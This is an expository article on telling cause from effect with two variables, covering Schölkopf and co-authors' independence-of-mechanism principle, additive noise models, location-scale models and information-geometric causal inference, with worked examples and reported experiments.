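# Telling cause from effect with two variables: the work of Bernhard Schölkopf and his co-authors

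## The two-variable problem and the independence of cause and mechanism

Researchers in causal discovery, a branch of statistics and machine learning, try to infer from data which variables influence which. They usually use observational data, meaning measurements taken without intervening on the system. Controlled experiments are better, but many would be too expensive, unethical or technically impossible. The smallest problem has only two variables. For example, given two unlabelled columns containing the altitude and mean temperature of many weather stations, can one tell which variable causes the other?

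Standard methods of causal discovery cannot tell which of two variables is the cause from observations of those variables alone. From 2008 on, Bernhard Schölkopf, a machine-learning researcher at the Max Planck Society's institutes in Tübingen, and a changing group of co-authors argued that this is possible under certain assumptions. The co-authors included Dominik Janzing, Joris Mooij, Jonas Peters, Patrik Hoyer and David Lopez-Paz. Their work led to three families of methods: additive noise models, information-geometric inference, and classifiers trained on examples. All three rely, some more directly than others, on the idea that the distribution of a cause carries no information about the process that turns the cause into its effect.

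### The task

*Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) considers two dependent variables, X and Y, where either X causes Y or Y causes X. The analyst must decide which, using only a finite sample of pairs (x, y) drawn independently from the joint distribution P(X, Y).

The notation do(x) means an outside intervention that forces X to take the value x and leaves the rest of the system untouched. Here, X causes Y if the distribution of Y after do(x) differs from its distribution after do(x′) for some values x and x′. Forcing a value differs from observing it, as Mooij and colleagues illustrate with empty batteries and broken starters in cars. The share of empty batteries among cars with a broken starter (a conditional probability) can differ from the share after someone has destroyed every starter (an interventional probability).

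Allowing only two answers excludes other sources of dependence. A confounder is a third variable, often unobserved, that influences both measured ones. For example, the number of breeding storks correlates with the number of births across countries, and land area may well drive both. Selection bias arises when both variables affect which cases enter the data. A mechanic who sees only cars that fail to start will find that a car with a good battery probably has a broken starter, although neither fault affects the other. Feedback is influence in both directions, as when warming melts sea ice and the darker surface then warms further. Mooij and colleagues assume that none of these is present and acknowledge that this simplifies the problem considerably. They also point out that epidemiologists and economists often know the direction beforehand and have trouble with confounders instead, so solving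 the two-variable task would not answer the question these researchers usually ask.

### Why the sample alone cannot decide

Most causal discovery algorithms work by testing conditional independence. Suppose X influences Z and Z influences Y. Then X and Y are dependent overall but independent among cases with the same value of Z. If X and Y each influence Z instead, they are independent overall but dependent among cases with the same value of Z. An algorithm can use such patterns to rule out some causal graphs. Graphs that imply the same pattern are "Markov equivalent", and no independence test can tell them apart. With two variables, there is nothing to condition on. Schölkopf (2019) notes in *Causality for Machine Learning* that any nontrivial statement of conditional independence needs at least three variables.

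Either variable, not only the true cause, can serve as the input of a function with independent noise. For each weather station, let E be the percentile of its temperature among stations at the same altitude. At every altitude E is uniform between 0 and 1, so it is independent of altitude, and altitude and E together determine the temperature exactly. This gives a model temperature = f(altitude, E). The construction doesn't use the fact that altitude is the cause, so it also works in the other direction. If E′ is the percentile of a station's altitude among stations at the same temperature, then E′ is independent of temperature, and altitude = g(temperature, E′). Mooij and colleagues give the general version for distributions with a positive density. The two models generate the same joint distribution and differ only in their predictions about interventions.

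In the best-known case both functions are straight lines. Let X and E be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

Y = X + E.

Then Y has variance 2 and covariance 1 with X, so the best linear prediction of X from Y is 0.5Y. What remains is E′ = X − 0.5Y, which equals 0.5X − 0.5E. Its variance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and its covariance with Y is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. For jointly Gaussian variables zero covariance implies independence. Hence

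X = 0.5Y + E′,

with E′ independent of Y, is a model of the same kind in the opposite direction, and no sample of any size can tell the two apart. An experiment could. Force Y to the value 10, and X keeps its mean of 0 if the first model is the causal one, while its mean moves to 5 if the second is.

So any method for this task needs a further assumption. Researchers call a causal direction identifiable when the joint distribution and the stated assumptions together determine it. One way to tell the two directions apart is to restrict the function that maps cause to effect, for instance by requiring that noise be added to its output. A more general way is to ask how the distribution of the cause relates to the mechanism, the process that produces the effect from the cause, written as the conditional distribution P(effect | cause).

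### Altitude and temperature

Schölkopf explains the idea with two imagined datasets of weather stations, one from Austria and one from Switzerland. The distribution of altitudes will differ between the two countries, so the joint distribution of altitude and temperature will differ too. But the conditional distribution of temperature given altitude may be rather similar, because it reflects the physical process by which altitude lowers temperature. The factorization P(altitude) × P(temperature | altitude) therefore has one factor that carries over from country to country, whereas both factors in P(temperature) × P(altitude | temperature) generally change.

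Marx and Vreeken (2021), in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, add a thought experiment about interventions. Lifting a city into the air would change its temperature according to the mechanism, but turning up the heating in every household would not change the city's altitude.

According to Schölkopf's principle of independent causal mechanisms, the process generating a system's variables consists of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". For two variables, this reduces to the independence of cause and mechanism, which means that changing the distribution of the cause does not change the mechanism, and that knowing this distribution gives no information about the mechanism. The principle does not restrict the dependence between X and Y themselves, which can be arbitrarily strong.

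The Beuchet chair, an optical illusion, illustrates a violation of independence. It consists of two separate objects that look like a single chair from one particular vantage point. Human vision normally relies on objects being arranged without regard to where the viewer stands, but here someone arranged them with the viewer's position in mind.

An analyst with one dataset from one country cannot see what stays constant when the altitudes change. That leaves the part about information, whose meaning is not obvious. Ordinary statistical dependence between P(X) and P(Y | X) is undefined because they are fixed objects, not random quantities.

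### The algorithmic version

Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, a preprint that appeared in a journal in 2010, took their measure of information from the theory of computation. The Kolmogorov complexity K(s) of a string s is the length of the shortest program that outputs s on a fixed universal computer. The algorithmic mutual information of two strings is

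I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y),

the number of bits one saves by describing them together. These equations hold only up to a constant that does not depend on the strings.

The measure applies to single objects, without any sampling. If two people each write down the same 1,000 binary digits, it seems that one copied from the other or that they agreed on the string beforehand. There is less reason to suspect this if the digits are the binary expansion of π, because a short program generates them, so the two strings share very little information despite being identical. Janzing and Schölkopf therefore take a large I(x : y) as a sign that one object influenced the other or that a third influenced both.

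Their algorithmic Markov condition extends this to whole causal graphs. Under this condition, an object shares no further algorithmic information with its non-effects once the shortest description of its direct causes is given. Equivalently, the joint complexity of the objects equals the sum of each object's complexity given the shortest description of its direct causes. Janzing and Schölkopf prove that the condition holds if a short program computes each object from its direct causes and an additional input, and these additional inputs are independent of one another.

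For two objects, the condition cannot tell cause from effect. If x causes y, it requires K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y | x*), and if y causes x, it requires K(x, y) = K(y) + K(x | y*), where x* and y* are the shortest descriptions of x and y. Both equations are true of any two strings, a fact known as the symmetry of information. Marx and Vreeken stress that the algorithmic Markov condition, like its statistical counterpart, therefore cannot separate Markov equivalent graphs such as X → Y and Y → X.

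Janzing and Schölkopf get further by applying the same reasoning one level up, to descriptions of the distributions instead of the data. Picture a source that emits x-values according to P(X) and a machine that turns each into a y-value according to P(Y | X). If the design of the source shares information with the design of the machine, something must account for the resemblance, and passing x-values from one to the other does not. They therefore postulate, crediting Lemeire and Dirkx with the earlier formulation, that X → Y is acceptable only if

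K(P(X, Y)) = K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)).

Under the postulate, the shortest description of the joint distribution is the shortest description of the cause followed by the shortest description of the mechanism. Since the joint distribution can be reconstructed from the split in either direction, neither split can have a description shorter than K(P(X, Y)). The true direction reaches this minimum, and the false one usually requires a longer description. If both directions require longer descriptions, neither satisfies the postulate, which suggests a confounder, selection bias or feedback.

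A counting argument suggests why describing the joint distribution in the false causal direction tends to take a longer description. Suppose P(X) is one of N possibilities and P(Y | X) is chosen separately from M. P(Y) generally depends on both choices, so it can take up to N × M forms, and so can P(X | Y). Describing P(Y) and P(X | Y) separately can therefore mean specifying both choices twice, which doubles the length of the description. Janzing and Schölkopf show that the increase is never more than this factor of two.

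### A coin and two humps

In their worked example, the cause X is −1 or +1 with equal probability. Given X, the effect Y is Gaussian with mean μ + λX and standard deviation σ, so X only shifts the bell curve. The distribution of Y has two humps, centred at μ − λ and μ + λ, if these are far enough apart. The description in the direction X → Y is short, since it needs only a fair coin for X and the three numbers μ, λ and σ.

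Now read the same distribution backwards. P(Y), the two-humped curve, already requires μ, λ and σ. The supposed mechanism is the probability of X = 1 given y, which works out as

P(X = 1 | y) = ½ (1 + tanh(λ(y − μ)/σ²)).

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1. Its midpoint is μ, exactly halfway between the humps, and the spacing and width of the humps determine its steepness, λ/σ². Separate descriptions of P(Y) and P(X | Y) must therefore specify μ and λ/σ² twice. If Y were the cause, the mechanism would have to match the distribution of its input for no reason. Under the postulate, this is enough to reject Y → X without examining the other direction.

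If μ = 0, λ = 2 and σ = 1, the humps sit at −2 and +2 and the matching sigmoid has steepness 2. With the same humps but a sigmoid of steepness 0.5, the y-values that go with X = 1 no longer form one bell curve around +2, because about 15 per cent of them come from the left hump. Janzing and Schölkopf call such a mismatched sigmoid "detuned". The resulting joint distribution would make Y → X plausible, because describing it requires separate parameters for the humps and the sigmoid.

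The example is persuasive partly because three parameters describe it completely. With real data, the analyst has no such formula, and the complexity of a distribution is much harder to determine.

### Objections and replies

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, meaning that no algorithm returns K(s) for every string s. Distributions pose a worse problem, because a coin's true bias may itself be an uncomputable number, and its complexity would then be infinite. Janzing and Schölkopf suggest describing probabilities only to a fixed accuracy, but even then they admit to "some unease" about the complexity of a true distribution. The postulate is best treated as an ideal from which to derive workable criteria.

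One substitute is minimum description length, which replaces the set of all programs with a chosen class of models. For X → Y, one adds up the bits needed to describe a model of X, the x-values given that model, a model of Y given X, and the y-values given that model and the x-values. One then does the same for Y → X and picks the direction with the smaller total. Janzing and Schölkopf had sketched such a rule but doubted that it followed from their condition, because the postulate concerns only distributions and the rule also counts the bits for the data. Marx and Vreeken connected the two by proving that, on average over samples, the ideal version of the total equals K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)) plus the entropy of the joint distribution, which is the same in both directions and so cancels. Their theorem covers distributions on finitely many values with rational probabilities, and the ideal version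 uses the true distribution as the model. A working implementation is limited to its chosen model class, and a poor choice can presumably reverse the inferred direction.

The other main substitute is Bayesian. Dhir, Power and van der Wilk (2024), in *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection*, place independent priors on the distribution of the cause and on the mechanism, then compare how probable the data are under each direction after averaging over the priors. Even if both models are flexible enough to fit any data equally well, these averages can differ, because independent priors on P(X) and P(Y | X) usually imply dependent priors on P(Y) and P(X | Y). The method has some chance of error where the two models favour overlapping sets of data. Dhir and colleagues estimated that chance as close to zero for their own model, using 100 simulated datasets of 1,000 points each.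 That estimate assumes that the priors describe reality, and it becomes less reliable the further reality departs from them.

Information-geometric causal inference, a method for nearly noise-free relations, is a third computable form of the principle.

A deeper objection is that causes and mechanisms need not be independent in nature. Janzing and Schölkopf call the independence of mechanisms a "first principle" and note that deriving it from their own framework would be circular. They argue that a complete causal graph contains every relevant link, so if two mechanisms share a complicated rule, something connects them, perhaps an engineer who designed both, and the graph was missing an arrow. This seems right as an account of what a complete graph must include, but it is little help to an analyst who has data on only two variables. If someone has tuned the mechanism to its input, the true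 causal direction may look more contrived than the false one.

Schölkopf also supports the independence principle with an argument from physics. Light scattered off an object carries information about the object, while the incoming beam does not, which is why photographs show the past and not the future. If the initial state of a physical system is algorithmically independent of the laws that govern its motion, the Kolmogorov complexity of the state cannot decrease over time. If complexity is treated as entropy, this is the second law of thermodynamics. The argument makes the principle seem natural for particles, but it gives much less reason to expect independence between, say, incomes and the spending habits that adapt to them.

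### Exchangeable data and Causal de Finetti

A later line of work returns to the Austrian and Swiss stations and uses the differences between countries directly. It starts by weakening the assumption that all data points come independently from one fixed distribution. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering it leaves its joint probability unchanged. Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025), in *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability*, illustrate this with two urns that hold different proportions of black and white balls. A hidden coin flip selects one urn, and all draws then come from it, with replacement. The order of the draws is irrelevant, but the draws are not independent, because each gives some information about which urn was selected. If the urns are 90 and 10 per cent white, the chance of white followed by black is 0.09, whereas independent draws would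 give 0.25. De Finetti's theorem, from 1931, states that every infinite exchangeable sequence has this structure, with draws that are independent given a hidden parameter.

In *Causal de Finetti* (2022), Guo, Tóth, Schölkopf and colleagues proved a version of de Finetti's theorem for pairs (X, Y). Suppose the sequence of pairs is exchangeable, and that once the first n values of X are known, the next one gives no further information about the first n values of Y. Then there are two statistically independent hidden parameters, θ governing X and ψ governing Y given X. This turns the independence of cause and mechanism into a statement about random variables. Guo and colleagues proved the theorem for binary variables, extended it to categorical ones, and conjectured that it holds for continuous ones.

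Two data points from each of many environments are enough to identify the causal direction. For example, the environments could be countries, with one data point from each of two stations per country.

- If X causes Y, then X₁ is independent of Y₂ given X₂.
- If Y causes X, then X₁ is independent of Y₂ given Y₁.

Let X be altitude and Y temperature. Given the second station's altitude, the first station's altitude does not help predict the second's temperature, so the first condition holds. The second condition fails because, even given the first station's temperature, a warmer second station makes it more likely that the country is low-lying, and therefore that the first station is lower. This asymmetry appears even if the effect of altitude on temperature is the same everywhere and only the altitudes vary, which is how *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation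 Learning* (2024) treats the same example.

The 2008 preprint already contained the condition in algorithmic form, with one sample cut into two halves instead of two stations. Janzing and Schölkopf imagined a source that emits the same long random string twice and a machine that cuts a few digits off one end or the other. If the machine trims opposite ends the two times, two input-output pairs are enough to reveal the causal direction, because the first input supplies exactly the digits that are missing from the first output but present in the second.

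Guo and colleagues tested the statistical version on simulated binary data in which X caused Y, with new values of θ and ψ drawn for each environment. They took two data points per environment, varied the number of environments from 100 to 4,000, and repeated each setting 100 times. The share of correct answers converged to 100 per cent. Because these data satisfied every assumption of the theorem, the result confirms that the test works as designed, but not how well it would work on real measurements. The test also needs a large number of environments and does not account for hidden confounders.

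It does not solve the original task either. If every pair comes from one fixed distribution, θ and ψ are constants, different data points are independent, and both conditions in the list hold trivially. Brogueira and Figueiredo add that a single exchangeable sequence does not help, because each variable in it occurs only once and a test needs repetitions. They defend exchangeability as the more realistic assumption. They reviewed the Tübingen pairs, a benchmark of real two-variable datasets whose causal direction experts take as known, and judged 74.4 per cent of the datasets to be better described as exchangeable, because hidden variables with unknown distributions affect them. They classified another 15.3 per cent as time series. The classification rests on their reading of each dataset. Even if it is correct, each pair is still one scatter plot from one environment, and finding its direction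 still requires an assumption about the mechanism.

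## Additive noise models

The percentile construction for the weather stations works in both directions because it lets noise enter the function in any way at all. In 2008 Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues, in *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models*, allowed it to enter in only one way, by addition:

Y = f(X) + E, with E independent of X.

This is an additive noise model (ANM) from X to Y. The function f can be any curve, and X and E can have any distributions. A joint distribution that has this form from X to Y usually does not have it from Y to X. An analyst can look for this difference with ordinary regression.

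The idea extends LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model), which Shimizu, Hoyer, Hyvärinen and Kerminen published in 2006. They proved that if Y = aX + E, a linear model with independent noise also fits from Y to X only when X and E are both Gaussian. Non-Gaussian data therefore reveal the causal direction. Hoyer and colleagues showed that a nonlinear f can also reveal it, even when X and E are Gaussian.

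### A worked case

Let X and E be independent and uniform on [0, 1], and let Y = X + E. Given X = x, Y is uniform between x and x + 1, so raising x moves this interval up but keeps its width the same. In any additive noise model, the cause likewise shifts the distribution of the effect without changing its shape.

In the other direction, the range of X depends on Y. If Y is 0.1, X must lie between 0 and 0.1, but if Y is 1, X can be anywhere between 0 and 1. In a model X = g(Y) + E′ with E′ independent of Y, the range of X would have the same width at every value of Y, so no choice of g works.

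The best prediction of X from Y is Y/2. The residuals, X − Y/2, have zero correlation with Y but still depend on it, since they lie within 0.05 of zero when Y is 0.1 and within 0.5 of zero when Y is 1. The method therefore needs a test that can detect any kind of dependence.

Curvature produces a similar asymmetry. Hoyer and colleagues use the example f(x) = x + x³ with Gaussian X and E. This curve is shallow near zero and steep further out, so the same noise in Y leaves more uncertainty about X near zero. Values of f(x) within 1 of zero come from x between about −0.68 and 0.68, but values within 1 of 10 come from x between about 1.92 and 2.07. A straight line has the same slope everywhere, so it doesn't produce this asymmetry.

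### The identifiability theorem

Write ξ for the logarithm of the density of X and ν for that of the noise. The forward model means that

log p(x, y) = ξ(x) + ν(y − f(x)).

Suppose a backward model X = g(Y) + E′ also fits. Then log p(x, y) is also a function of y plus a function of x − g(y). Differentiate this second form twice with respect to x, and divide by the mixed derivative with respect to x and y. The result is −1/g′(y), which does not depend on x. The same ratio computed from the forward model must then not depend on x either, and this requirement works out as

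ξ‴(x) = G(x, y) ξ″(x) + H(x, y),

where f and ν alone determine G and H. For any fixed y this is a linear differential equation, and the values of ξ, ξ′ and ξ″ at a single point determine its solution. So for a given function and noise distribution, the log-densities of the cause that allow a backward model all lie in a three-dimensional space. The space of all possible log-densities has infinitely many dimensions, which is the sense in which Hoyer and colleagues call the direction identifiable in the "generic" case.

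The theorem assumes that all densities are strictly positive and that all functions, including the densities, are three times differentiable. It also requires some y for which ν″(y − f(x)) f′(x) is non-zero at all but countably many x. Roughly, this excludes functions with flat stretches and noise whose log-density is a straight line. The theorem can fail without positivity. In a counterexample from Hoyer and colleagues, X takes values only in two separate intervals and f is constant on each, so the joint density can fill two squares and stay the same when x and y are exchanged. The theorem doesn't cover the uniform example either, but the direct calculation is enough in that case.

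The linear-Gaussian case is the best-known exception. When X and E are both Gaussian it is the only one, because a backward model then forces f to be linear. Another exception uses the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve with density exp(−x − e^(−x)). If X and E both follow it and Y = −X + E, then

X = log(1 + e^(−Y)) + E′,

with E′ independent of Y. The forward function is a straight line and the backward function is a curve. LiNGAM can identify the direction here because it admits only straight lines, whereas the more general method cannot. Admitting more functions makes a method applicable to more data, but also gives the wrong direction more ways to fit.

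Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013), in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*, generalised the Gumbel example and found that it needs an exact match between the parameters of the cause, the noise and the function. They also restated Zhang and Hyvärinen's 2009 result that, under mild conditions, every exception belongs to one of five classes. In all five, f is linear or strictly monotonic. The direction can therefore always be identified when f takes the same value twice, as a parabola does.

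### The procedure and its four outcomes

Hoyer and colleagues first test whether X and Y are dependent at all. If so, they regress Y on X, compute the residuals and test whether these are independent of X. They then do the same with X and Y exchanged. The two tests have four possible outcomes:

- Only the model X → Y passes, which suggests that X causes Y.
- Only the model Y → X passes, which suggests that Y causes X.
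- Both pass, so either could be right and the data cannot decide.
- Neither passes, so the process is more complex than an additive noise model allows.

They used Gaussian processes for the regression, which do not fix the shape of the curve in advance. They also tried two other techniques and got much the same results. They warn that overfitting can lead an analyst to accept a model that should fail.

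They tested for independence with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). HSIC uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two values are, to measure whether data points with similar inputs also tend to have similar residuals. With a suitable kernel, its value for the full distribution is zero only if the variables are independent. In the uniform example, points with Y near 0.1 all have residuals near zero, a pattern that HSIC can detect and correlation cannot.

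The four-way reading needs a threshold for rejecting independence, and Mooij and colleagues point out that nobody knows the right one. The residuals come from an estimated curve, and errors in that curve can make them depend on the input even in the true causal direction, so a standard threshold may reject correct models too often. Mooij and colleagues avoid using a threshold by assuming that exactly one direction satisfies an additive noise model. They compute HSIC in both directions and choose the one with the lower value. However, this method returns a direction even when both models fit or neither does.

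In work that reached a journal in 2016, Mooij and colleagues proved that the forced choice is consistent, meaning that the chance of picking the right model tends to 1 as the sample grows. Their theorem has three main conditions:

- The joint distribution satisfies an additive noise model in exactly one direction.
- The regression method's average squared error, measured against the true regression curve, tends to zero in both directions.
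- The kernel is bounded, non-negative and Lipschitz continuous (it has no arbitrarily steep slopes), and the product of the two kernels can detect every form of dependence. The Gaussian kernel qualifies.

The main difficulty was showing that the dependence caused by regression errors becomes negligible in large samples. The theorem covers the HSIC value with a fixed kernel, not the p-value that Hoyer and colleagues used. It gives no guarantee for any particular sample size, or when the true mechanism is not an additive noise model.

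### The 2008 experiments

Hoyer and colleagues simulated data from y = x + bx³ + n, where b controls the curvature and a second parameter controls how Gaussian x and n are. They ran 100 trials of 300 points at each setting and used a 2 per cent significance level for the tests. With Gaussian variables, the procedure identified the correct direction once b was far enough from zero. With b = 0, it did so once the variables were sufficiently non-Gaussian. It also worked for positive b, where x + bx³ is invertible. Friedman and Nachman had already noted that non-invertible functions can help identify causal direction, and this result was evidence that invertible functions can too.

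These simulations satisfied the model by construction, so the three real datasets are a harder test. In the table, a small p-value is evidence against the model being tested.

| Data | Direction taken as correct | p-value, correct direction | p-value, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Faithful geyser | duration of eruption → time until the next | 0.5 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Abalone, a shellfish (500 animals) | age → shell length | 0.19 | below 10⁻¹⁵ |
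| German weather stations (349) | altitude → mean temperature | 0.017 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The geyser data give the clearest result, but that result depends on how the measurements are paired. When Hoyer and colleagues instead paired each waiting time with the duration of the eruption that followed, the tests rejected both directions. The p-value was below 10⁻¹⁵ for the chronological direction and 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ for the reverse. For the abalone data, the correct model passes the test even though the variance of shell length depends on age, so the assumption that the noise is independent of age holds only approximately.

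The weather stations are the most awkward case. The model with altitude as the cause has a p-value of 0.017, which would fail the 2 per cent test from the simulations, so under the four-way reading neither model is acceptable. Altitude is favoured as the cause because this p-value is far larger than the one for the reverse model. That is a sensible reason to prefer one model, but it compares two poor fits, and the identifiability theorem does not cover such a comparison.

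Peters and colleagues later analysed the same stations with hours of sunshine as a third variable. The residuals of temperature were again not clearly independent of the other variables (p = 0.012). They suggest that geographical location may be a confounder, that sunshine and temperature may influence each other through cloud formation, or that the noise may not be additive. Their method still correctly identified altitude as a cause of temperature, whereas LiNGAM reversed the direction. The method can therefore give the right result even when its assumptions are moderately violated.

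### From "fits only one way" to "causes"

The theorem shows that if X causes Y through additive noise, the backward model will almost always fail. It does not imply the converse, which the analyst needs, that X is the cause if only the model from X to Y fits. Y could cause X through a mechanism without additive noise that happens to produce the same joint distribution. The percentile construction shows that such a mechanism exists mathematically for practically any distribution.

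Mooij and colleagues call the inference an "empirical assumption" and treat it as a special case of Occam's razor. They admit that they cannot quantify how likely its conclusion is. One could object that simplicity is a poor guide here, because noise in nature need not be additive.

Janzing and Steudel (2009), in *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory*, have a better answer. They agree that many real mechanisms are not additive noise models, but argue, as with the coin and the two humps, that if Y were the cause, P(Y) would have to match the mechanism P(X | Y). In the uniform example, the density of Y is a triangle that rises from 0 at Y = 0 to 1 at Y = 1 and falls back to 0 at Y = 2. At each value of Y, the width of the range of possible X values equals the density of Y.

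Janzing and Steudel prove a general version. If an additive noise model fits from X to Y, then

(log p(y))″ = −∂²/∂y² log p(x | y) − (1/f′(x)) ∂²/∂x∂y log p(x | y).

Someone who knows P(X | Y) can therefore reconstruct P(Y) given only the slope of f at one point, the slope of log p(y) at another, and the positions of the two points. So P(Y) and P(X | Y) share at least as much algorithmic information as the complexity of P(Y) minus the information needed to describe those slopes and positions. This counts against Y → X, given the postulate that cause and mechanism share no algorithmic information.

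Janzing and Steudel also conclude from the bound that the inference is more reliable when P(Y) is complex. A Gaussian P(Y), by contrast, takes only two numbers to describe, and in the linear-Gaussian case one still needs two after learning P(X | Y), so neither direction looks contrived.

This reply seems strong for a model that fits well in one direction. Janzing and Steudel extend it to distributions that are close to an additive noise model, but only for variables with finitely many values. The reply gives much less support to a forced choice between two models that both fail. It also assumes that cause and mechanism are independent, so any doubts about that assumption apply to the reply too.

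### Noise whose spread varies

The abalone data show a common way for an additive noise model to be wrong, which is that the spread of the effect changes with the cause. The post-nonlinear model of Zhang and Hyvärinen handles some such cases by passing the sum through another invertible function:

Y = φ(f(X) + E).

If φ is the exponential function, for example, the noise multiplies the effect instead of adding to it, so larger values vary more. Zhang and Hyvärinen proved that the direction is generally identifiable in this model too. Peters and colleagues note that it is harder to fit than an additive noise model. The model also ties the spread of the effect to its level, since both depend on X only through f(X).

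Location-scale noise models remove that tie by giving the spread a function of its own:

Y = f(X) + g(X)E, with g positive.

Immer, Schultheiss, Schölkopf and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Location-Scale Noise Models* that the causal direction is identifiable in these models except in "pathological cases". If a backward model also fits, each value of x gives a different differential equation for the log-density of Y, and a single density must solve them all. Nobody has fully characterised the exceptions.

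In the uniform example, the extra freedom lets a location-scale model fit perfectly in the wrong direction. Given Y, X is uniform on an interval of width w(Y) centred at Y/2, so X = Y/2 + w(Y)U, where U is uniform between −½ and ½ and independent of Y. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only causes with unbounded range.

On data with varying spread, though, the larger class can work clearly better. In one of Immer and colleagues' simulated datasets, an additive noise model fits the wrong direction slightly better, by a log-likelihood difference of only about 0.001, while the location-scale model fits the right direction better by about 0.155. Their method, LOCI, estimates f and g in both directions, then compares either the likelihoods or the dependence between the input and the rescaled residuals (Y − f(X))/g(X).

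The likelihood version with a neural network identified the causal direction correctly for every pair in five synthetic collections with additive, location-scale or multiplicative noise. These collections matched its assumptions closely, although one had non-Gaussian noise. The independence test helped considerably on eight other benchmarks, which were more likely to violate the assumptions. The neural-network version with the independence test had the highest average accuracy over all 13. A location-scale method by Strobl and Lasko was slightly more accurate on the decisions with the highest confidence.

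### How certain is the decision?

Prakash, Xia and Erosheva (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery*, reviewed how such methods report uncertainty and found that many implementations return the direction with the weaker dependence. They credit Hoyer and colleagues with allowing inconclusive outcomes, but note that the 2008 paper did not develop this into a formal testing framework. They propose interpreting all four test outcomes. Rejecting both directions suggests that the model class is wrong, and rejecting neither suggests that there is too little data or that the direction is unidentifiable. They also resample the data many times and report how often each outcome occurs.

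Their simulations compare these paired tests with DirectLiNGAM, a version of LiNGAM that always picks a direction. Each setting had 100 datasets of 3,000 points in which X caused Y. When the relation was linear and the noise clearly non-Gaussian, both methods were right every time. When Y instead depended on X raised to the power 1.5 or 3, DirectLiNGAM chose the wrong direction in all 100 datasets. Resampling did not reveal the error, because DirectLiNGAM also chose the wrong direction every time on the resampled data. The paired tests rejected both directions in every dataset. In the linear-Gaussian case, DirectLiNGAM chose one direction in 45 datasets and the other in 55, while the paired tests rejected neither.

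When the noise was slightly non-Gaussian, DirectLiNGAM chose the correct direction in 96 per cent of datasets, whereas the tests found it in 70 per cent and were inconclusive in the rest. An analyst who must choose a direction and has good reason to trust the model may therefore do better with DirectLiNGAM, which always picks one. If there is no good reason to trust the model, the simulations support using the tests, because a method can be perfectly stable under resampling and still be wrong.

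Prakash and colleagues also analysed three real datasets that looked roughly linear. DirectLiNGAM got all three wrong. Two of the datasets record the speed of a ball at an early and a later point on a track. In the one with 94 runs, the tests favoured the correct direction, but did so in only 62 per cent of resamples. In the one with 202 runs, the tests rejected neither direction. The third dataset records daily temperature and ozone in a Swiss town. There the tests rejected both directions, and an earlier analysis by Schkoda and Drton suggests that a confounder may be the reason.

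Three datasets are too few to establish how well the approach works in practice, and all three analyses used linear models. Prakash and colleagues chose a test that accounts for residuals coming from an estimated line, which deals with the threshold problem in the linear case. They got similar results when they used the test on simulated post-nonlinear models, but they have no general proof that it is valid for those models. It is still unknown how confounding, feedback or dependence between data points would affect the four outcomes.

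## Information-geometric inference and the test on real cause-effect pairs

Additive noise methods infer the causal direction from the noise. If Y is an exact, invertible function of X, there is no noise, and each variable can be predicted perfectly from the other. In *Inferring deterministic causal relations*, first presented in 2010, Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues (2012) proposed information-geometric causal inference (IGCI) for this case. IGCI compares where the function is steep with where the data are dense.

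### Slope and density

Let Y = f(X), with both variables rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and f increasing from f(0) = 0 to f(1) = 1. If X is the cause, the independence of cause and mechanism implies that the density p(x) carries no information about f. IGCI replaces this requirement with a much narrower one that an analyst can compute:

∫ p(x) log f′(x) dx = ∫ log f′(x) dx.

The left side is the average of log f′ over the actual values of X, and the right side is its average over evenly spread values. They are equal when p and log f′ are uncorrelated on [0, 1], which means that the values of X don't tend to cluster in either the steep or the flat parts of the curve.

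The right side is never positive. Because f rises by 1 over an interval of length 1, its average slope is 1, and the average of the slope's logarithm cannot exceed the logarithm of the average slope, which is 0. The right side equals 0 only if f is a straight line. The average of log f′(X) should therefore be negative when X is the cause. The inverse function has slope 1/f′(x) at the matching point, so the backward score is the same number with the opposite sign. IGCI infers X → Y if the average of log f′(X) is negative and Y → X if it is positive.

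The asymmetry arises because f maps a wide range of x-values to a narrow range of y-values where it is flat. The density of Y at f(x) is p(x)/f′(x), so it tends to be high where f is flat, which is where the inverse function is steep. If Y were the cause, its values would coincidentally be concentrated where the mechanism is steepest.

For example, let X be uniform on [0, 1] and Y = X². The slope is 2x, so the forward score is the average of log(2x) over [0, 1], which is log 2 − 1, or about −0.31. The backward function is √y, and its score is +0.31. Half of the y-values lie below 0.25, where the square root is steepest. If the density of Y were unrelated to the slope of √y, the backward score would be ½ − log 2, or about −0.19.

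To estimate the score from real data, an analyst can sort the points by x and average the logarithm of |change in y| / (change in x) between neighbours. The score equals H(Y) − H(X), where H is differential entropy. On a fixed interval, H is highest for an evenly spread variable. Computing the score this way requires only the two separate distributions, not the pairing of x-values with y-values. If there is no noise and the function is increasing, ignoring the pairing loses no information, because the two distributions determine the function.

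### Is the condition reasonable?

Daniušis and colleagues call the justification of this condition "the most delicate part of our theory". *Justifying Information-Geometric Causal Inference* (Janzing, Steudel and colleagues, 2014) gives a more intuitive argument. The average slope is 1, so slopes of 10 or more can cover at most a tenth of the interval, whereas slopes below 1 can cover almost all of it. Data that lie mainly on steep parts are therefore suspicious, but data that lie mainly on flat parts are not. For 100 points from the example above, the logarithms of the backward slopes add up to about 31. If the 100 y-values were drawn uniformly at random from [0, 1], the chance of a total that large would be less than one in ten trillion.

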